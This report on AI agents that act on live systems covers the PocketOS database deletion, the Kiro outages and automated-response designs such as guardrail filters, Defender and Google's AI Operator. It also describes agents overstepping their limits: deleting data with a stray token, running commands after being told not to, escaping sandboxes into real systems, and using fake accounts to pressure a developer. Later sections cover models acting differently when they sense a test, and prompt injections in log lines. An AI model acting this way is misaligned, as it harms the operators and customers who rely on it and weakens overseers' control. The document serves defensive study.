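On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS in staging, a copy of a system used for testing. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from the hosting company Railway. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. The agent came across a credential that didn't match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway one deletion command. The volume held the production database. Deleting it took nine seconds and also removed the backups that PocketOS could see.

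The next morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Reports disagree about the credential. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it an AWS key, which would belong to a different company's cloud. Crane and Railway, the two parties involved, both describe a Railway token. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses under which customers reach a service. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the token was "account scoped", the broadest kind Railway offers, which gave access to everything in the account.

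Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, including a project token that a customer can restrict to one environment, such as staging, but concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both have a point, because a project token can confine its holder to one environment but apparently doesn't limit what the holder can do there. Crane presumably needed to manage his live service's domains. A token restricted to the production environment would have let him do that, but it would probably also have let the agent delete the production volume.

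Railway restored the data on the Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that it did so within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway keeps additional disaster backups at another site, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. But for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and his customers had to work as if it wasn't.

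### What the agent assumed

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane later asked why it had, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether production used the same volume. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A language model can give a plausible explanation of a past action that doesn't match what led to it. Railway confirms the command and the token. The guess about staging is plausible, but the only evidence for it is the agent's own text.

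The agent also listed the safety rules it had violated. One of them, as the agent quoted it, forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at a hosting company is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, though its purpose clearly did. Crane concludes that instructions can only advise a model and that enforcement has to happen elsewhere, for example where the hosting company receives commands. He cites an earlier case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

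Several safeguards might have prevented the deletion or reduced the damage. The last column is a judgement based on the two accounts.

| Safeguard | On 24 April | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for the agent | in place | none |
| Token restricted to staging | on offer, but no use for managing live domains | would probably have blocked the deletion |
| Token restricted to managing domains | missing, according to Crane | would have blocked the deletion |
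| Approval through a channel the agent can't use | missing for direct commands | would have worked if the person recognised the volume |
| A delay before permanent deletion | only for deletions through Railway's website | database offline, but easy to restore |

Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. His first example, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet that requirement, because an agent can type the name too. A message to someone's phone would be better. Still, even a weak confirmation could have helped here if it had displayed the word "production", because the agent apparently thought it wasn't affecting production.

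Railway chose the delay, announcing a week later in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that volumes deleted by direct command would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the website already were. This is the kind of rollback Zhang and Gong proposed, and it takes little work because nothing has to be rebuilt. The delay would not have kept the database online, though, and over a long weekend the 48 hours could pass before anyone noticed the deletion.

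Railway already had many of the right protections. Its website asks for confirmation before it deletes a project, and customers can review other changes before they take effect. Railway's own agent works through a fixed set of tools and holds back destructive operations until a user has reviewed them. The PocketOS agent bypassed these protections because it had found a token that worked without them. To know what an agent can do, an operator therefore has to consider every credential it can read, including those it was not meant to use.

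Similar accidents followed. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a production system for a test one and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season after someone gave it access to the production server.

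### Testing Amazon's argument

Amazon's claim that any tool or manual action could have caused the same outage is true in an important sense, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment if the engineer's role had not included permission to do so. People and ordinary programs also do great damage with permissions they shouldn't have. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that AWS blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025, which was far more serious than the one in December.

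Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, Railway customer antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command. The customer was trying to fix a conflict between two volumes by deleting one, and the post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the command deletes permanently and that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the website. Railway therefore knew of the gap before the agent deleted PocketOS's data. The employee didn't offer to recover the customer's data from the disaster backups, although Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway keeps them for everyone.

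The two mistakes began differently, however. The customer meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas the PocketOS agent's task didn't call for a deletion. The agent came up with the idea itself and searched for a credential that would allow it. A developer doing the same task would have had little reason to open an unrelated file and try a token meant for web addresses. The token was always too powerful, but it was much less dangerous when only people used the machine.

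The same applies to Amazon's comparison with "any developer tool". A conventional deployment program deletes an environment if somebody wrote or ran a command to delete it, but Kiro itself chose to delete this one. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, but it happened because of Kiro's choice. Amazon's account treats the role as the cause and Kiro's choice as a "coincidence".

Both matter, as an invented example shows. An engineer with an overly broad role makes ten changes a week to a live system, and one change in 10,000 is a disastrous deletion, so a disaster happens about once every 19 years. An agent with the same role and error rate makes 200 changes a week and causes a disaster about once a year. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if that's right for each change, the number of disasters grows with the number of changes,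 and Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, according to Engadget. Removing the permission to delete would prevent these disasters in both cases, which is the best argument for Amazon's emphasis on access control.

Amazon's decision to introduce peer review also suggests that the misconfigured role wasn't the whole problem. If it had been, correcting the role would have been enough, without a second person to judge whether a change is sensible. The Decoder similarly argues that introducing such safeguards only afterwards is hard to reconcile with blaming user error. Amazon could fairly reply that peer review also catches bad human choices, and that the company improves its controls after every incident, however small.

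Amazon later disputed AI's role in several outages of its online shop in March 2026. Fortune (2026) cites reports that an internal document first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems had let the engineer's error spread too widely.

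In that incident the AI had no permission to change anything, and its inference could affect the live system only through a person. The inference still contributed to an outage. By Amazon's reasoning, an AI tool's error would hardly ever count as a cause, since a stricter control could nearly always have contained it. This reasoning helps engineers decide what to repair, because a permission is easier to fix than a model's judgement, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often an agent will cause trouble with the permissions it still has.

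### Has an AI security agent caused an outage?

A search found no public case in which an AI security agent's containment action caused an outage. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the search was limited and companies rarely publish such failures. The Stack counts about one full public post-mortem a year from AWS, and the Cost Explorer incident became widely known only because employees talked to a newspaper.

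The closest cases involve automatic enforcement with no known AI agent, and Railway has been both the enforcer and the target. According to Over (2026), in *Incident Report*, Railway introduced anti-fraud rules on 11 February 2026 after detecting a new pattern of abuse. The rules also matched legitimate customers. Railway's system sent shutdown commands to their programs, including databases, and kept them from restarting. Much as in McAfee's 2010 case, a false positive triggered an active response. Railway was releasing the rules in stages, which helped to limit the damage to less than 3% of its machines.

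Three months later, on 19 May, Google Cloud suspended Railway's own production account, on which much of its service depended. According to Railway's report, by Khanduri and De Arkland, Google restored access to the account 19 minutes after Railway's first alarm, but the machines remained stopped and their disks inaccessible. As with Cloudflare's R2 Gateway, restoring the account took less time than restoring everything that depended on it. The report describes the suspension as an incorrect "automated action" that affected many accounts. According to InfoQ (2026), Google had not publicly explained it, so outsiders can't tell whether a fixed rule, a trained classifier or something else had flagged Railway. One Railway customer made an emergency move to another cloud provider.

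## How current deployments limit what an agent may do

The simplest way to prevent outages like those at AWS and PocketOS is to give the agent no permission to change the live system. In 2026, several organisations described designs that do this, as well as designs that let software act within limits.

### Agents that mostly read

The team behind Kiro, the Amazon tool involved in the December 2025 outage, uses it to investigate faults in Kiro's own service. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, explains that each alarm opens a ticket and a program starts an agent session for it. The agent reads the relevant playbook from an index of 107, then searches logs and other records. It posts its findings to the ticket, linking each claim to the query behind it.

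At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's answers were breaking off midway. Within 14 minutes, the agent had narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity, found that customers were affected, and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer replied with one sentence telling the agent which way to proceed.

The agent's AWS accounts are read-only, so it can't use them to restart a server or delete an environment. AWS's permission system enforces this limit, which makes it much stronger than the written rules the PocketOS agent broke, provided this agent can't find a more powerful credential. The agent also may not make the final decision, and engineers review the new playbooks it drafts. Under the 2007 taxonomy, its work is passive response.

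According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The rest presumably include posting to tickets and filing escalations to other teams, which can also cause trouble. Ten agents that detect the same incident could file ten escalations, so the team added a shared tracker that allows only one per incident. The agent's memory is another weak point, because the system adds stored corrections to every later session, and a false one could mislead many investigations. Somarouthu admits that the pipeline collecting these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending.

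Agents can save time even when they are only allowed to read. *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of how Google runs its services, reports a controlled comparison in which AI-generated suggestions about the cause shortened the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026) reports that engineers at the design company Figma resolve complex security alerts about 70% faster with agents. Figma's agents also prepare code fixes, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

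### Agents that propose changes

A code fix usually takes the form of a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of the program. In a design AWS published for its customers, an agent writes the fix on a separate copy of the code, a developer approves it, and the normal release process installs it. The reviewer sees exactly which lines will change. But the agent runs without asking for confirmation and can use a command line, so what it can do also depends on what its machine can reach.

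Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for the system that tests and builds its software. The company's *Claude on call* describes an agent that posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens and mostly offers fixes as pull requests. The engineer who built it also runs a second agent that can make changes itself. It turns feature flags up or down to control how much traffic gets a new feature, and watches for problems as it does so.

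A flag suits automatic control because turning it back is usually quick. But the second agent has the engineer's own permissions, as AWS's tools did before the December outage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues reject this arrangement. At Google, an agent must have its own identity and receive only the permissions it needs, when it needs them.

### A closed action list and a filter

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* describes a system that can block attackers and shut down their programs, though its language model never writes a command. It has two layers. One limits what the model can do, and the other filters what goes into and comes out of it. An alert passes through them as follows:

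1. Software on each machine reports events to a central manager, which groups them into incidents.
2. An input filter checks the log text. It should pass a line that describes an attack, such as a failed login, and stop one that contains instructions to the model.
3. The model analyses the incident and chooses from a closed action list: block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prepared script. It supplies only the argument, such as the address.
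4. An output filter stops replies that contain personal data or details such as internal addresses and passwords.
5. The manager checks that the action is on the list and the argument has the right form, then inserts the argument into a prepared command.
6. A last check allows only approved programs and rejects suspicious characters. The command then goes to the machine concerned, after a person's approval if the operator requires it.

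The filters are themselves calls to a language model. The researchers tested the input filter on 1,000 harmless log lines and 200 adversarial ones, and compared it with the same model working alone.

| Set-up | Adversarial lines caught | Harmless lines blocked | Model calls per request | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0% | 1 | 0.31 seconds |
| Full filter | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3 | 14.14 seconds |
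| Full filter after a check for known disguises | 95.0% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 14.11 seconds |
| Small model first, full filter only if it is suspicious | 58.0% | 0% | 1.15 | 0.18 seconds |

The 94.5% figure should be read cautiously because the adversarial lines were all requests that a model should refuse. The researchers took 150 from public collections and made the other 50 by disguising such requests, for example with look-alike letters. The filter might still miss text like that of Pasquini and colleagues, which contained no orders.

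Blocking a line can also help an attacker. The main model never sees a blocked request, so adding an obvious injection could keep an attack from being analysed. The harm is small if a person looks at every blocked alert, but large if nobody does.

A harmless request needs three model calls in a row, one for each filter and one for the analysis. On the single desktop-class computer used in the test, 5% of requests took more than 27 seconds. That delay is too long for every login, so the researchers rule out inline use, in which traffic waits for the system's decision. Putting a small model in front removes the delay but lets 42% of the adversarial lines through. Faster hardware would shorten each call, but the calls would still have to run one after another.

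The researchers then attacked a working installation in three ways, with every action requiring a person's approval.

| Attack | Alerts | Actions the model proposed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | 26 | 36 blocks of the attacker's address | nothing |
| Opening a remote command session | 14 | 1 process to kill | wrong target |
| Misusing a valid account | 14 | 4 blocks of the attacker's address | should have disabled the account |

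The proposals appeared 19 to 58 seconds after the alerts, and the system carried out none of them. The researchers say the argument check would have rejected the wrong target in the second row because it wasn't in the form of a process number. They also count the third row as a success for the closed list, since the list includes blocking an address as a "safe" action.

Blocking an address may not keep out an attacker with a stolen password, who can come back from another address. It isn't always safe either. The DNS server's address in Ptacek and Newsham's example is correctly formed, so it would pass the argument check.

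All five named actions are active responses, and none reverses another. The researchers acknowledge that the list favours containment, and that patching or restoring an earlier configuration would need a longer list or a person's approval.

### Microsoft Defender's attack disruption

Microsoft Defender's attack disruption feature acts against intrusions without waiting for approval. It combines signals from computers, email and user accounts to decide which of them an attacker controls, then cuts those off. The feature uses several kinds of machine learning, including small language models, but it chooses from a fixed set of actions and doesn't write its own commands. The last column below is a judgement about who would lose service if Defender made a mistake.

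| Action | Effect | Who would be affected by a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Contain device | blocks communication with a suspicious device | its user, and anyone who relies on it |
| Contain address (preview) | blocks the address of a device that Defender doesn't manage | everyone behind that address |
| Isolate device (preview) | cuts off most of a device's traffic, for a limited time | its user |
| Contain user | stops an account from reaching protected devices | one person, in part |
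| Disable user | suspends the account | one person, or every program that uses the account |

Microsoft says it keeps confidence at 99% or higher for containment actions, "based on real production data". The figure is Microsoft's own and refers to precision, the share of detections that are real. At Axelsson's imaginary site, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise only about one false alarm every seven weeks to reach 99% precision.

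Microsoft may well achieve this, because it can combine many signals before acting and leave doubtful cases alone. But precision doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses. Microsoft also classifies the detections itself, using machine learning and expert review. It first runs a detector in audit mode, then releases it gradually. Both precautions would have helped in the McAfee case.

Microsoft illustrates the speed with an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company. A user had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code. Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after the first alerts, spending 102 seconds deciding, 14 starting the response and 12 carrying it out. The isolated computer could still communicate with Defender, which avoided the problem in the Swedish experiment, where a block also cut off the monitoring.

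Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal passwords and gain a lasting foothold. That is plausible, but this is one case chosen by the vendor, and nobody knows what the attacker would have done next. According to the timeline, the file was opened before 09:22 and the first alerts came at 09:23:20, when the second stage of the attack was already running. Automatic isolation applied only to workstations at that point. Isolating a workstation by mistake usually affects one person, while isolating a server could stop a whole department.

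#### Exclusions and undo

Customers can exempt users, groups of devices and addresses from automatic containment, though Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it. A customer has to open a support case to switch the feature off entirely. Defender's response is then passive, meaning it sends alerts but takes no action.

Microsoft's set-up instructions explain that attack disruption runs without manual approval at the "semi" automation levels. These include "Semi - require approval for all folders", under which all remediation actions otherwise need approval. Only "no automated response" exempts a device group, and that setting also turns off automatic investigation. An administrator who chose "require approval" might reasonably but mistakenly believe that no computer could be disconnected without a person's approval.

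Microsoft says a security team can undo any of the automatic actions. *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how an operator selects the device or user and releases it. Microsoft also warns in its set-up instructions that a program that regularly checks whether all current employees have working accounts could accidentally undo an action by reactivating an account Defender had just disabled.

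A more serious problem arises if the action locks out the people who would undo it. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes an attacker who deliberately triggers high-confidence detections so that the defence disables the organisation's own access. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports the research as a warning that an attacker could, under certain conditions, get all user accounts disabled. The 99% figure offers no protection here, because the attack is real, so the detection is correct and the harm comes from the response.

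Enriquez calls for safeguards that depend on an account's privileges. A simple version would exempt one emergency administrator account from automated response. That account would then be the most valuable one for an attacker to steal, so the organisation would have to protect it another way, for instance by keeping its password offline.

### Which actions need a person

Defender's documentation divides permission mainly by user, device and address. Permission can also be divided by the risk of the action. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, describes each level of autonomy by the tools an agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it can't bypass. The survey distinguishes proposing a change from carrying it out. The evidence it found is fairly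 strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete for agents that change things.

Google has a similar scale. The table is based on the levels that Papapanagiotou and colleagues define, and its examples reflect a judgement about where the other designs belong.

| Level | Investigates | Approves | Carries out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | person | person | person | an alarm and nothing else |
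| 1 | software | person | person | Kiro's triage agent |
| 2 | software | person | software | the closed-list system, as tested |
| 3 | software | software | software, for defined cases | Defender's attack disruption; Anthropic's flag agent |
| 4 | software | software | software, through a whole incident | none of the designs here |

At levels 0 and 1, the software's own part is passive. From level 2 up, it makes active responses.

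Google's AI Operator, an agent that is the first to respond to alerts, acts alone on minor incidents but needs a person's approval for critical operations. Google gives an agent more autonomy only for specific kinds of incident, after it has performed well enough when compared with answers that human experts have checked.

The agent can't run its own commands. It sends each request to a separate program, which simulates the action in a dry run, checks that the target belongs to an open incident, and looks for other actions under way. If the risk seems high, the program lowers a level 3 request to level 2 and refers it to a person. Engineers can also pause all agents' actions at once with a "red button".

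The risk of an action can change from hour to hour, and a fixed list of "low-risk actions" would not reflect these changes. Taking a group of servers out of use may be harmless at night and dangerous at peak load. Similarly, the damage a response does in Toth's model depends on what is already blocked. The program runs the same checks on requests from people, which fits Amazon's point that people can cause the same outages as agents.

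During a large outage the risk is high everywhere, so the program would likely send most requests to people just when they are busiest. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how often its actions were wrong, so it is hard to tell how well the division works.

### What approval can catch

Requiring approval adds the time it takes someone to notice a request, understand it and answer. The delay hardly matters for Kiro's triage agent, since its investigation takes many minutes. At QNET, a person who needed only two minutes to approve the isolation would have almost doubled the response time, and approval could easily have taken longer at night. A time-limited isolation partly avoids the choice between speed and human review, because the software acts at once and a person can review the action afterwards. If nobody does, the isolation ends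 automatically, though the attacker may still be there.

The delay is worthwhile only if reviewers catch bad proposals. The 2026 accounts give little direct evidence of how often reviewers do this, but they do give reasons for doubt.

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, who helps keep Anthropic's service running, calls Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve 2025, he asked it about a rise in server errors. Claude found that about 200 accounts were all sending exactly 22 images and traced them to a batch of some 4,000 accounts created at the same time. It concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug.

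Claude is less reliable at finding causes. Anthropic's servers keep intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to process a whole conversation again for each new word. If they lose the cache, they have far more work to do, and the graphs show requests and errors rising together. Each time this happened, Claude concluded that demand had grown and recommended adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. Written instructions fixed this particular case, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other cases, and he says new colleagues "will immediately be swayed".

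This is one engineer's experience, and newer models may do better. Kiro's triage agent did better in a similar case, where an alarm looked like a shortage of capacity across a whole model. It checked where each failed request had gone and traced 96.5% of the errors to two groups of servers, though Somarouthu presumably chose a case that went well. Palcuie's example shows why approval may fail when it matters most. He recognised the mistake because he had seen the same outage many times. A newcomer on call at night would have had only a plausible explanation and a graph that seemed to confirm it.

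Human review can become less reliable as the number of proposals grows. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that if AI multiplies the amount of code, reviewers who check it line by line will tire and start rubber-stamping it. The same could happen with remediation actions. In an invented example, an agent proposes 100 actions a week, 5 are wrong, and reviewers catch 3 of those, so 2 get through. If the agent proposes 400 actions, 20 are wrong, and the tired reviewers catch only 6 of those, then 14 get through, seven times as many as before.

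Reviewers also see only what the agent proposes. In the closed-list test, 14 alerts about a remote command session led to a single proposal. The system limits repeated actions against the same target, which may explain some of the missing proposals. But if the agent had missed an attack, reviewers would have had nothing to reject. The four misplaced address blocks would also have been hard to catch, because each targeted a real attacker. To catch them, a reviewer would have had to notice that the stolen account still worked.

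Palcuie also worries that engineers who only approve fixes will stop learning how the system breaks. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially, and want engineers to design the limits on agents instead. That may be a better use of engineers' time than fixing routine incidents. However, when AI Operator can't find the cause of an incident, it hands the incident to a person, who has to solve the hardest cases with less practice on routine ones.

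## Where a learned agent differs from a rule-based response system

Most of the limits that Google, Microsoft and others place on their agents would also suit an ordinary program. Approval, read-only access and gradual release guard against badly written rules as well as bad decisions by a model. But a learned agent's behaviour comes from training, not from rules that somebody can read. This raises several problems, some of which older systems share. The agent may invent its own actions, repeat one mistake at every stage of a response, use access it was not meant to have, behave differently in tests than in live use, or leave the checking to other agents.

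### Actions that nobody listed

Toth's software compares responses that somebody has already described, and ADEPTS inserts addresses and ports into existing commands. An agent with a command line can combine commands into an action that nobody has described, so nobody has estimated how much disruption it would cause.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company considered its most capable model when it published the card in April, gives a small example. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation, a test run that no longer produced useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model used a method that took down all similar evaluations, including other users'. Any table that rates actions by the damage they do would have given "stop one evaluation" a low rating. The model's action did much more damage, and it would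 not have been in the table.

A closed action list makes the comparison possible again. In the constrained-action design, for example, the model can only pick from a few prepared actions, so an operator could rate each of them in advance. However, a short list may not contain the repair that an unusual fault needs. Adding an entry such as "run any command" would allow that repair, but the operator could no longer rate every possible action in advance. Some learned systems avoid this problem, such as the defenders in the CAGE contests, which learn by training but choose from a fixed set of actions.

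Toth's calculation requires a description of what a response would change, such as which firewall rules, but the response doesn't have to come from a list. An agent might therefore keep some of its flexibility by writing a new plan, and separate software could add the plan's changes to the model and total the penalties before anything runs. Google's dry run is a step toward this. However, software can easily predict the effect of a firewall rule but not of an arbitrary script, and the map of the network still has to include every dependency that matters.

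Bilal and colleagues propose a broader "operational assurance contract". For each level of autonomy, it specifies the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must have, the independent checks, a budget for its actions, and duties for gradual release, rollback and auditing. The agent could still compose its own plans within the contract. They present the contract as their own synthesis and don't count it as evidence that the approach works.

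### One mistake at every stage

In older designs, a detector supplies the alert and perhaps a confidence score, and a separate program chooses the response. An agent may itself read the logs, conclude that an attack is under way, choose a response and judge whether it worked. Bilal and colleagues point out that interpretation and execution merge into a single flow, so a misread dashboard or an unclear manual can lead directly to a change that affects availability.

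Suppose an agent misdiagnoses 10 of every 100 incidents (the figures are invented). A separate check on the results that catches 80% of these mistakes misses two. If the agent instead checks its own results, starting from its original diagnosis, and catches only 20%, it misses eight.

Something like this could have happened in the case Palcuie describes, where a cache was lost and Claude wrongly blamed the errors on rising demand. It recommended adding servers, which might well have reduced the errors by handling the extra work that a lost cache creates. An agent judging its own repair would then have had good reason to think its diagnosis was right.

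Rule-based systems can make the same kind of mistake. When ADEPTS blocks a harmless customer and no attack follows, it raises its rating of the block. With either kind of system, someone has to judge the result by a measurement that doesn't depend on the diagnosis, such as the share of customers' requests that succeed. Alarms based on this sort of measurement went off five minutes after the R2 takedown, before anyone knew the cause.

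An operator who lets an agent judge the evidence also needs to know whether its confidence is well calibrated, meaning that when it states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. The expected-cost rule depends on this calibration. In the Swedish experiment, shutting down the payroll server was worthwhile only if the defender was more than 71% sure that the attacker controlled it. An agent that states 90% confidence but is right in only 60% of such cases would shut down the server when it should have left it running.

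Earlier research is mixed on whether language models are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence in words, which is closer to what an agent does in a written report. But both studies used models that are now several generations old, and tested them on answering questions, not handling incidents. Bilal and colleagues include calibration in the evaluation they propose for operations agents. A limited search found no study that had measured it during live incidents.

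Poor calibration is manageable if it is consistent. If past records show that an agent is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, other software can use the lower figure. Collecting those records takes time, though, especially for agents that are seldom wrong. To show with 95% confidence that an agent errs in less than 1% of incidents, a company needs about 300 consecutive incidents without an error, because an agent with a 1% error rate would get through 300 without one only about 5% of the time. At ten incidents a week, that takes about 30 weeks.

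### Access the agent was not meant to use

The PocketOS agent deleted a database with a token it had found in an unrelated file. Anthropic has since measured how often its models do something similar when they can. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The researchers deliberately weakened each sandbox and placed something outside it that would help with the task.

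According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* ("Anthropic launches the Siren honeypot system"), the test covers 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The model's instructions may stress urgency or include a request to search for something, but they never include an order or permission to leave the sandbox. A second, properly secured sandbox surrounds the weak one so that the test can't affect real systems.

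The newest models do much better than those from the middle of the year. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, covers the November release for which Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure for Mythos 5, released in June, was 39%. 杨 gives a narrower count, which includes only use without reasonable authorisation:

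| Model | Used outside resources without reasonable authorisation |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The models in the last row still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they seldom used what they found there.

These percentages can't be used to predict how often an agent will misuse access at work, because every scenario contained a hole in the sandbox and an incentive to use it. Figures from ordinary use are far lower. Anthropic reported in September that, according to its monitoring, Mythos 5.1 overstepped its permissions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and did so to finish the user's task. A completion is a single response from the model, and handling an incident may take dozens. At 50 completions per incident, a rate of 0.01% would mean one case in 200 incidents, though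 many of those cases might do no harm.

Instructions helped more than the PocketOS case would suggest. When the researchers told the models what kind of sandbox they were in, what they could access, and that they should stop and report if they lacked a permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. The researchers then added a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox and an automatic check of each command against what the user wanted. With all three measures, unauthorised use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. The instructions may have worked better here because they described the limits of the models' access and what to do on reaching them, whereas PocketOS's rule, as the agent quoted it, banned certain git commands.

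It is still fair to blame the operator for the security hole, as Amazon probably would, and Anthropic also stresses that such measures don't replace a properly configured sandbox. But the operator then has to find every stray credential before the agent does, as the PocketOS case showed.

In the summer of 2026, models also got out of test environments and into real systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out through a previously unknown flaw and accessed the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents involving Claude, then later a fourth in a set of transcripts the first search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*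 (2026), Claude's instructions in all four cases described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

These models were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how an agent would act when repairing a server. The false instruction is more relevant, because an operator who wrongly tells an agent that it is working on a test copy may remove its main reason for caution. The PocketOS agent apparently made the same wrong assumption without anyone telling it.

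### Tests that predict less

A Microsoft Defender rule matches the same files in audit mode as in block mode, because nothing in the rule depends on whether the run is a test. Audit mode can therefore reveal a bad rule before it does damage. An agent, however, reads text that may reveal a test, and it may act differently as a result.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws attention to Anthropic's own measure of how often this happens. An investigator examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during simulated conversations and tasks, and a separate judge looked for links between awareness of a test and a concrete choice. The judge found such links in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.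 The direction isn't obvious. A model might be more careful because it expects someone to be grading it, or less careful because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

The same uncertainty applies to models' improvement since Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested.

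In June, Anthropic had rated misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low, based on its own automated assessment. The two results are compatible, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the model ran without its cybersecurity safeguards. Still, a company that had read only the June assessment would hardly have expected 9 of 43 runs to go wrong under those conditions.

Old tests also become less useful when the model is replaced often. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos Preview in April 2026, then released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 around the beginning of September. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. At this rate, about three new versions would appear during the 30 weeks that the company in the earlier example needs to collect its 300 incidents.

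A newer model can also be worse than its predecessor in some areas. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in a model's tendencies as a limitation of its analysis.

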